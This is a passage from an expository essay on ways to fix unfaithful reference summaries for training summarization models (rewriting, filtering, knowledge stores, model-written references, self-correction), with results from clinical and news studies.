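Rewriting did much better than the other repairs on both measures. Loss truncation had almost no effect, and Adams and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't unlearn what it had first learned from the full data. Filtering halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage.

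An experienced clinician also rated summaries of ten hospital stays on a five-point scale. Training on the more freely rewritten references raised consistency with the notes from 1.5 to 3.5, but lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7. The program edits one sentence at a time without regard to its place in the summary, which may make the references less coherent. The sample was very small, although rating it took the clinician four days.

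The measures also miss some errors that rewriting introduces. In the paper's main example, a doctor wrote that a patient with a cough received two kinds of Robitussin, a cough medicine. The notes mention the cough but not the medicine, though the statement was probably true. The program replaced it with a sentence saying that the patient was on BiPAP, a machine that helps with breathing, when she arrived on the ward. This contradicts the notes, which indicate that emergency staff had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer and that she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. Adams and colleagues present the new sentence as supported, and a count of missing terms would not catch the error because "BiPAP" appears in the notes.

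### Supplying the missing knowledge

A developer can also add the missing facts to the source and leave the reference unchanged. If the model can read that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, it can reduce its loss by looking up the county instead of guessing. Of the automatic repairs, only this one is designed to keep such true additions.

Dong and colleagues added Wikidata facts about places to XSum articles, but this barely improved either ROUGE or support for the summaries. An automatic measure of support rose from 23.71 to 24.15, and random facts also raised it to 24.11. One problem was that the model's input was limited to 1,024 word pieces in total. Each fact took up about eight words or word pieces, so most of the hundreds of facts per article must have been cut off.

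Dong and colleagues' system for correcting names, which helped with places but not with people or organisations, avoids this limit by searching a separate store of facts. To measure how much the store helped, they blanked out the names in the XSum references and tested how well two programs could restore them. On references with at least one name missing from the article, the program with the store was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary language model. The ordinary model could evidently infer or remember most of the names without the store. The store would be more useful for facts the model hasn't learned, if someone keeps it up to date.

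Correcting names also slightly lowered the scores for support from the article, from 22.84 to 21.32 on one measure. On the strict view this is a drawback, but on the tolerant view it may only mean that the measure lowers the score for true additions. Neither version of this repair can recover news that a database lacks.

### Replacing the references with a model's summaries

According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, a language model can write hundreds of new reference summaries in a few hours, while a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes for each. The study used model-written references only for scoring. Averaged over three sets of human ratings, they brought BERTScore much closer to people's judgements of relevance and slightly closer to their judgements of coherence. The improvement on relevance was also large on XSum.

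The new references have quirks of their own. The researchers asked for two-sentence summaries, but Llama 2's reference for the Manchester football match has four sentences. It calls the match "thrilling", the equaliser "stunning" and another goal "sensational". Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from the same family, also called the equaliser "stunning", and its summary got the highest score of the three in the example. Both models may have taken the word from the BBC's report, but a shared preference for such words would also raise the score. The study averaged over references from two model families, but this doesn't remove quirks that both families share.

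Summaries written by models can also contain errors. If developers trained a new model on these summaries, the loss would reward it for repeating the errors, just as it rewards a model for repeating a journalist's additions. A model's errors may do more harm, because the journalist's additions are usually true.

Seethakantha and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a model correct its own work. A detector flagged possible hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B's patient summaries, and the model revised the summaries. They then trained the model to prefer the revised versions to the first drafts, without using the doctors' summaries. Hallucinations fell from 29 to 15, with unsupported details falling from 21 to 7 and contradictions staying at 8.

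The choice of model mattered about as much as this repair. Gemma 3 4B, an even smaller model, produced 15 hallucinations without fine-tuning, although only one clinician counted them.

It is also unclear why the repair worked so well. The best version used MedCat, a program that identifies medical terms, to flag those missing from the source. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested MedCat on similar summaries, only about 3% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations, and it found only a fifth of the hallucinations present. The model may have learned to stay close to the source in general, even though most of the flags were wrong.
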